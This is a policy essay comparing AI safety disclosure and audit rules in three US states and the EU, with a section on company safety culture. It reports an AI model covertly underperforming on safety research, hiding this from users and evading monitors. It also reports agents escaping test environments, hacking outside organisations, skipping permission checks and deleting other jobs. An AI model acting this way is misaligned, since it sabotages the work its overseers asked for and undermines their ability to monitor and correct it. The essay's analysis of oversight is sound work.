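Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations strongly influenced by the industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Much of the technology industry also lobbied against the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

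From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and explains its own methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with any permitted redactions.

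These terms are better than those of most voluntary evaluations, because the developer can't veto publication. But the audit concerns compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the developer's thresholds make sense. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The developer still chooses its auditor and decides what to redact, and the state's officials receive the same redacted copy as the public.

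The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are long established for financial accounts, but the closest equivalents for AI safety are recent proposals, such as the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. Two competent auditors could therefore reasonably disagree about how much checking the law requires.

### The EU's report for officials

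A developer that follows the EU's code sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report has to include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For these tests, the developer must describe:

- how it ran the test, and what tasks the test contained
- how it scored the answers and elicited the model's abilities
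- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and across model versions and settings
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs
- what access and resources the internal and external testers had

Much of this overlaps with STREAM. The requirement for random samples is stricter, since STREAM asks for one example question, which the developer can choose. The developer must also justify its decision to release the model and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This description resembles STREAM's falsification condition, but it covers later changes and doesn't have to specify which test results would have changed the developer's mind.

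The developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

The code also normally requires outside evaluation. A developer may go without it if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none, and it must explain this to the AI Office. Evaluators count as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. After release, the developer must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their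 findings by more than 30 business days.

The public is entitled to much less information. Developers must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Unlike the American laws, the code doesn't require them to explain what they removed. European officials could therefore know far more about a test than Californian officials do, even though the European public might be entitled to less information than the Californian public.

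Following the code is optional. A developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### One release under all four sets of rules

Suppose Northway, the invented company with the virology test, now has annual revenue of $10 billion. In March 2028, it releases its model in all three states and the EU, and it follows the EU's code.

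| Subject | What the public receives | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, with any redactions explained | An unredacted copy, for the AI Office |
| Virology test | A summary of the assessment and its result | Tasks, scoring, elicitation, comparison with experts and five random answers |
| Decision to release | A summary of the steps Northway took under its framework | A detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail |
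| Outside testers | How far they were involved | Their access and resources, any available reports, and why Northway chose them |
| Use inside the company before release | Northway's general approach, in the framework | Periodic risk summaries for the three states; a description of the use for the AI Office |
| Yearly audit | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing more |
| The team member who thought one attempt was too few | Nothing | Nothing |

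Northway's shorter description of its virology test would probably be an adequate summary in all three states, though it would score very badly under STREAM. The public would learn the model's score and the experts' average. Officials in Brussels would also learn that the test had 120 questions, with one attempt at each, so they could work out that the gap between the two scores was within the margin of error. California's disclosure rules would not entitle its officials to these details.

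Whether Northway broke the law depends on where it wrote down its release rule. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates all three state laws. If the framework said that the company would run an uplift study unless the model scored clearly below the experts, the attorneys general could sue, and the Illinois auditor should report the deviation. If the rule appeared only in an internal test plan, breaking it would not violate these laws.

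Making voluntary policies binding therefore has an unfortunate side effect, which is that companies can avoid legal risk by making vague promises instead of specific ones. The rule that Northway wrote down in advance was the best feature of its evaluation, but a cautious lawyer would have advised the company to keep it out of the framework.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Northway could therefore argue that its staff misunderstood the statistics.

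California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of Northway's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of revenue, which would be $300 million for Northway.

### Models that stay inside the company

The American laws require a public report when a developer deploys a model, and New York and Illinois define deployment as making the model available to a third party. A developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model that only its employees use, such as Anthropic's Model 2 in the summer of 2026. Instead, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. It can propose another reasonable schedule, which New York and Illinois have to agree to, while in California the developer only has to submit it in writing. All three states exempt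 these summaries from their public-records laws.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single format for risk reports that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. They note that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

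With a quarterly schedule, officials could easily miss such a period. If a company used a model internally for six weeks, starting at a random point in a 13-week quarter, there is about a 46 percent chance (6/13) that a summary would fall due during those weeks, so the state would more likely than not get its first summary after the announcement. Maheshwari and colleagues instead want a developer to write a report whenever it starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in it that this use is safe.

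The guide would generally limit the report to the most capable or most dangerous internal model, which keeps the work manageable. Companies would share indicators of insider threats, such as employees who might misuse the model, mainly with regulators and in confidence. This is one of the stronger cases for secrecy, since publishing a company's weaknesses against its own staff would help anyone planning to exploit them. But the guide has no legal force, and a company can meet its duties with a much shorter report.

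Developers must also report certain incidents, but the American definitions are narrow. In New York and Illinois, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but caused no deaths or injuries. Under these laws, a similar incident would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives developers five days to report them.

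### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This objection is strongest for test methods, because an outsider can see that a company has published no report, but not that it ran a test five times and summarised the most convenient result.

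In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53, accusing OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that it had not put in place. OpenAI said it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Such disputes depend on how precisely a company worded its framework, which gives companies another reason to prefer vague wording.

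Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about California's law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state still has important choices to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

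So far, California's disclosure rules rely more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but the rules don't require developers to supply the data behind a summary. Some people involved in the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One writer now works for the California office that receives the summaries, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

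Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on subjects including security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents that summer: the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily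 disclosed documents insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases could begin in December, though the decision might be delayed until January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

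The cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers agents that escaped during tests. If they are right, the EU's rules would be weakest during internal testing, when outsiders already know least. Even if they are wrong, the cases would mainly concern containment and security. Neither the EU nor California appears to have penalised a developer for describing its tests inadequately.

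### What companies promised voluntarily

The laws build on promises companies had already made. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried them out. They could hold back information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they agreed to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They did not promise to publish the methods or results of any particular test.

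Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published frameworks by the Paris summit and now report tests against them, although Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it that August. Mistral had published no dangerous capability tests for its flagship model by June 2026.

Companies can also change their voluntary commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its framework, which helps explain why it reported no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if its safeguards were not ready. It committed instead to publishing regular risk reports, which it has done so far. The change gave the public more information about Anthropic's risks but less assurance that the company would stop development if those risks became too high.

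SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, but it requires a large developer to publish any material modification of its framework within 30 days, with a justification. This requirement doesn't cover promises made outside the framework. If Anthropic and OpenAI want outsiders to rely on their offers to host embedded evaluators, they could write the terms into their frameworks, where state attorneys general could enforce them.

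The US government began testing models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, giving the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI was still taking part when it released GPT-5.5. The government can learn a lot from this testing, especially about subjects that require classified knowledge, but the public learns only what the institute or the company decides to publish.

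There were also talks in 2026 about an industry standards body. Even without legal powers, such a body could influence what developers disclose, because all three state laws require a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the industry agreed to report the number of attempts for every test, a company that didn't would have to explain its approach or noticeably leave the subject out. But if developers controlled the body, they could agree on a standard they already met. The body's value to readers would depend on whether outsiders had votes and whether anyone checked compliance.

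### Should the law prescribe the details?

One argument for more prescriptive rules is that they would make results easier to compare. OpenAI counted the best of 12 attempts on its hacking challenges, while Anthropic reported single attempts, and both practices would satisfy a duty to publish summaries. Illinois will require machine-readable summaries to help people verify claims about models, but software can't compare two scores if neither file includes the number of attempts.

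Specific rules are also easier to enforce. An official can quickly check whether a report includes a human baseline or a reason for omitting one, but judging whether a summary is detailed enough takes expertise, and a company can defend almost any summary in court. Rules that apply to every company would also protect the more open ones, which now give critics and competitors material that secretive companies withhold.

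The main argument on the other side is that the science is changing too quickly. Singer and colleagues write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Tests can become obsolete within a year. A law passed in early 2025 might well have required the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and companies would still have to run it after it had stopped distinguishing between models. Running mandatory tests also leaves staff less time to develop better ones.

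Differing state requirements could also raise developers' costs. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of this kind. Completing four sets of detailed, slightly different forms would create work without making anyone safer. Detailed reports also contain more statements that could turn out to be false, so companies might have lawyers write them and be less candid about their doubts.

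These objections apply much more to rules about which tests to run than to rules about which facts to report. Readers need the same few facts, such as the elicitation method and the baseline, whatever test a company uses. The EU's code already requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, without naming a benchmark, and lists what the developer must explain about them.

The cost argument is also weaker for companies that follow the code, because they have already written the descriptions. Before publishing them, the companies would have to remove dangerous details and genuine trade secrets carefully, but they wouldn't have to run new experiments. Audits cost more, but the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic level is at most 0.12 percent of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois audit rule covers.

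A regulator can use detailed reports only if it has staff who can interpret them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that the office lacked the capacity to follow developments in frontier AI. Publishing more of each report would let outside researchers help interpret it. New York's new office could test this approach from January 2027 by requiring developers to report a few basic facts about each evaluation, while letting them choose which evaluations to run.

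## What does open reporting show about a company's safety culture?

A law that requires a company to publish its test methods can't make anyone there act on the results. Whether they do depends on the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine what happens when safety conflicts with speed or profit. Outsiders rarely see this culture directly, and they may read too much into the company's safety reports when trying to judge it.

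### An idea from nuclear power

The term "safety culture" comes from the investigation of the Chernobyl accident. In 1986, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to help explain why the reactor's operators had disabled safety systems and broken operating rules to finish a test. In 1991, the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety problems get, as an overriding priority, the attention their importance deserves.

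Inspectors look at what people do, because they can't observe attitudes. In a good safety culture, staff report errors, including their own. Managers stop work when a safety problem is unsolved, even if stopping is expensive. The organisation also acts on what it finds.

Written reports can give a false picture of a company's safety culture. In 2001, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded the American regulator to let it postpone a shutdown for inspection. When workers examined the reactor early the next year, they found that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel to a thin inner lining. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the regulator.

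### What a safety report can show

| Sign of a good culture | What a report can show | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report errors | Faults that the company chose to publish | Faults that staff missed or were afraid to raise |
| Managers stop when necessary | Delays and cancellations that the company announced | How often tests failed, and how hard staff had to argue |
| The company acts on findings | The fixes it made | Findings it ignored, and whether the fixes work |

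System cards are an especially poor record of stopped launches, because developers normally write them only for models they have decided to release. Suppose one company tested 15 models, rejected three and released 12, while another tested 12 and released them all. Each would publish 12 cards, and a reader could not tell from them which company had rejected any models.

The cards may also describe a safer setting than the one in which staff use the model. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies' published evaluations may not have been representative of how they used their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies.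 A card could accurately describe a product's safeguards but give readers little information about the precautions that staff take at work.

Outsiders also have trouble judging whether employees feel free to raise problems. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the allegation was true and the company was only protecting its secrets, other employees could have become more reluctant to speak up, and a system card would not show this.

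### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on October 3, 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company looks for problems in its systems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these are getting bigger as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces these passages from TechCrunch. Robinson's examples of such failures included the break-in at Hugging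 Face.

Trial and error can reveal faults that appear only when many people use a system, and planning can't anticipate them all. But trial and error is acceptable only while the failures are small enough to recover from. Robinson only has to show that a company that learns mainly from its failures will eventually have one that is too large, not that a catastrophe is close.

He wants AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with careful planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. That calculation doesn't hold if a single mistake can switch off both.

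Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he added (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He is only partly right, because nuclear engineers could teach an AI company a good deal about backup systems and checking procedures but could not tell it whether a model has dangerous goals. Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of how well models match human values "coarse" and wants a new science of controlling dangerous autonomous systems (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

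OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its test environments, expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

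OpenAI could cite some expensive decisions. In the week of Robinson's essay, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. In late September, it had paused training for the second time in three months after disclosing another escape from a test environment. It had also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents and said searching its records for further incidents was costing over $500,000 a day.

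The pauses in training fit Robinson's description, because OpenAI stopped after its agents had already escaped. The cancelled launch fits it less well, since the company's tests revealed the problem before release and its managers acted on the result.

Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI produces its safety reports. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Josh Marshall writes that Robinson led the people who explained the technical teams' work to outsiders, though he is not a programmer or data scientist himself. Marshall trusted him partly because he had joined OpenAI as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and changed his mind there. But Marshall suspected that after three years Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone.

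Robinson was not the first to make this complaint, although people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI continued to publish long safety reports between the two resignations. In the passages that reporters quoted from his essay, Robinson criticises the company's pace and lack of experience but doesn't accuse it of misstating results. If he is right, a company can report its results accurately and still move too fast.

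### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Unlike Robinson's insider account of one company, the Harvard Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is an outside study of how developers respond to evidence of risk. Stephen Casper and three co-authors published it on November 18, 2026.

Researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86 percent).

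Companies got credit for responding to 25 findings. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the evaluator whose work had prompted it, so a developer that quietly fixed a fault would get no credit.

Something similar can happen when the evaluator describes the fix and the developer doesn't. SecureBio's account of OpenAI's update to GPT-6.2 Astra came after the period the study covers. But if an evaluator's report were the only public account of such a change, the finding would fall into the 86 percent.

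The size of the gap between action and documentation makes a large difference. Suppose companies acted on a share *a* of the 179 findings, and documented a share *d* of those actions in the way the study requires. The study measures only the product of the two:

a × d = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

If companies documented half of their actions this way, they acted on about 28 percent of the findings. If they documented a fifth, they acted on about 70 percent. They could even have acted on every finding and documented only 14 percent of what they did. The published figures can't show which is closest to the truth.

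The definition also requires judging whether a response was proportionate to the risk, and two careful people could disagree about that. The study was published less than four months after the last evaluation reports in its sample, so some companies may still have been working on a fix. The definition can also make companies look better than they are, because a well-documented safeguard can still be ineffective.

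When an AI developer doesn't reply publicly to an outside evaluator, its silence is much weaker evidence of inaction than it would be in some other industries, because AI developers generally have no duty to answer. By contrast, when American accident investigators send a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to answer, and the investigators track what happens next. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up would help.

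Governments' record was hardly better. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent therefore measures how rarely companies say publicly what they did about the findings. This is still a modest criticism of their culture, because a company that had dealt with most of the findings could publish a list of what it did, without details that would help an attacker, with little work compared with the fixes themselves.

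### Three explanations for openness

A company may publish a detailed, self-critical report because it already has a good safety culture. People who are used to discussing faults with one another may find it natural to discuss them in public, and a company that fixes its faults has less to hide.

Open reporting may also help create a good safety culture. Someone who has to report whether a filter was active must first find out, and an outside reviewer may ask again. Anthropic's dealings with METR provide some support for this. METR's embedded researcher found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic patched some of them. Anthropic also improved its pilot risk report after METR's comments, although a better-argued report doesn't necessarily improve safety.

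Robinson's experience suggests that this effect has limits. He oversaw 12 safety reports, yet wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. Preparing a report for every launch may have become part of the rush.

A company may publish reports to protect its reputation. Søren, a commenter on an online forum, dismissed the companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing". Søren gave little evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable because detailed reports can reassure a company's customers, employees and regulators even if they don't affect its decisions.

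More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company. Its researchers might want to publish a fault because they think others should know about it, while its managers agree because they expect candour to make the company look responsible.

### Disclosures that a company could have avoided

An admission that harms the company making it is better evidence of honesty than a good test result, because a company concerned only with its image would prefer to keep quiet. But this is true only if the company could have kept quiet. When Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, the public did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's later account was useful, but because the attack was already public, it shows less about whether the company would admit faults that nobody else has noticed.

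*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post, summarises a failure that Anthropic admitted in its risk report that month. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked dangerous biology requests were off for all traffic from contractors who give feedback on the company's models. In that time, about 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models.

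One mistaken setting turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, which would have shown that the filters were off. Robinson's layers of backup are supposed to prevent this kind of shared failure.

Anthropic later used one of its own models to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 transcripts that were not deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result depends on the company's own model and covers only the transcripts that still existed. Anthropic also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

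The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic reports errors, because outsiders would have struggled to discover this one. It is also evidence of a serious weakness, because an important safeguard was off for eleven months before anyone noticed. Anthropic published two risk assessments during that time, its pilot report and its February report, which shows that a company can sincerely believe its safeguards are running when they are not. The disclosure may not have been entirely voluntary, because California prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic now knew that an earlier rating had been too favourable.

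The same risk report describes a smaller incident that Anthropic could probably have kept secret more easily. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover the employee or these agents, so staff learned of the problem from the damage. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

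OpenAI made a comparable admission on November 4 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when asked to help with some safety research. They then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 percent when it was safety research. The model did not tell users that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

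OpenAI found almost no such gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI could not find the exact cause. It argued that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, would have been defensible.

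OpenAI is unlikely to have published this report to manage its reputation. It needs its models to help with safety research, and it told customers and regulators that its newest model had secretly done some of that research badly. Outsiders would have struggled to trace the gap through training because they don't have the intermediate versions of the model. But the report alone can't show whether OpenAI acts on what it finds. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks later, and readers would learn more about its culture if it published the same comparison for that model and explained what it had changed.

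A company may also be more candid about some things than others. The August risk report that disclosed the missing filters also contained the "not yet by a factor of 2" wording that METR criticised. Anthropic was frank about a fault it had already corrected but less so about an estimate close to one of its own thresholds. Disclosures that oblige a company to do something expensive therefore deserve more weight.

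By that standard, Anthropic's handling of a test by the UK AI Security Institute is mixed evidence. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July, and in ten runs models acted against real targets on the live internet. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, which it had tested with the normal safeguards removed. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" mainly because of this result, although it had not yet seen the transcripts and thought its own arguments probably still supported the previous, lower rating. The company took an outside finding seriously, but a new rating doesn't make a model safer and would probably not count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition.

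### The price of disclosure

A company that discloses more gives its critics more to quote. In February 2026, Tech Brew cited Anthropic's finding that its latest model had an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" and contrasted this with the company's written ban on helping to make weapons. The Next Web reported the missing filters under a headline about 133 million chats. Gioino used OpenAI's own technical report as evidence that the company's monitoring had failed.

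All of this is legitimate journalism, and the public needs to know about such failures, but it can mislead readers who compare companies. Suppose Northway and a rival each have ten serious faults in their safeguards. Northway looks hard, finds eight and publishes them all. The rival finds two and publishes one. Someone who counts published faults will conclude that Northway is eight times as careless, even though Northway can now fix eight of its faults and the rival doesn't know about eight of its own.

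A company has the most incentive to stay silent about a fault when the fault is unlikely to leak. Few outsiders would have heard about the deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster, for example, if the company had stayed silent. If a company expects an admission to cost it $10 million and a discovered cover-up to cost $100 million, silence has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent.

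Some readers reward candour. The blogger who wrote about Anthropic's risk report found the descriptions of incidents more useful than the risk ratings, because they were specific claims that could turn out to be false. The Future of Life Institute's index also gives companies credit for sharing information. But a good grade may not make up for damaging news coverage, especially when a competitor has published nothing a journalist could use against it.

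Disclosure rules would help if they applied to every company and covered the same kinds of fault, because a company would then no longer stand out just for being honest. Robinson also concluded that "stronger incentives for safety" had to come from outside the company. He thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture, but rules can at least make an open culture easier to maintain.

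Open reporting does not prevent doubts inside a company. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not give a specific reason for leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular decision. But it does suggest that someone working on safety at a relatively open company can still see it fail to act on its values.

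### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful addition to a safety report would be a dated history of each serious fault: when it began, who noticed it, when the company fixed it and when it told the public. If open reporting improves a company's habits, staff should find faults sooner as they gain experience with it, and preparing a report should sometimes lead them to find one. If the company reports mainly to protect its reputation, most disclosures should come shortly after an outsider finds the fault, or when one is about to.

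Companies could also publish a record of every model they considered for release, including those they rejected or delayed. The record would show how often a bad test result changed a decision. They could list what they did about each outside finding and explain any decision not to act. That list would remove much of the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's figure.

Evidence about whether staff can speak freely has to come from the staff. Outsiders could survey them anonymously, asking whether they have ever seen a safety concern delay a launch and whether they expect to suffer for raising one. The questions would need better answer options than those in Anthropic's survey about automated research, and the outsiders would have to publish how many people declined to answer.

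More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to let outsiders assess their operations and oversight as well as their models. It also asks them to let evaluators explain where they disagree with one another and with company employees. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to decision records. With that access, an auditor could compare a published account of a launch with what managers knew at the time.

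Outsiders could test some habits directly. With senior managers' agreement, an evaluator could turn off a filter in a harmless test channel and measure how long it took someone to notice, report and fix the problem. Even a simple automatic check, such as sending one forbidden request a week through every channel, would probably have revealed Anthropic's missing filters within days instead of months.

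The disclosure laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027 offer another test of whether open reporting improves a company's safety culture. If openness is only a result of a good culture, forcing a secretive company to publish more should reveal its faults without changing how it works. If reporting builds better habits, the company should begin to find and fix faults faster after a year or two. Any improvement will be hard to attribute to the laws, because the companies' models and the public pressure on them will change at the same time. The test would also require data on how quickly each company found its faults before the law applied, which only the companies have.
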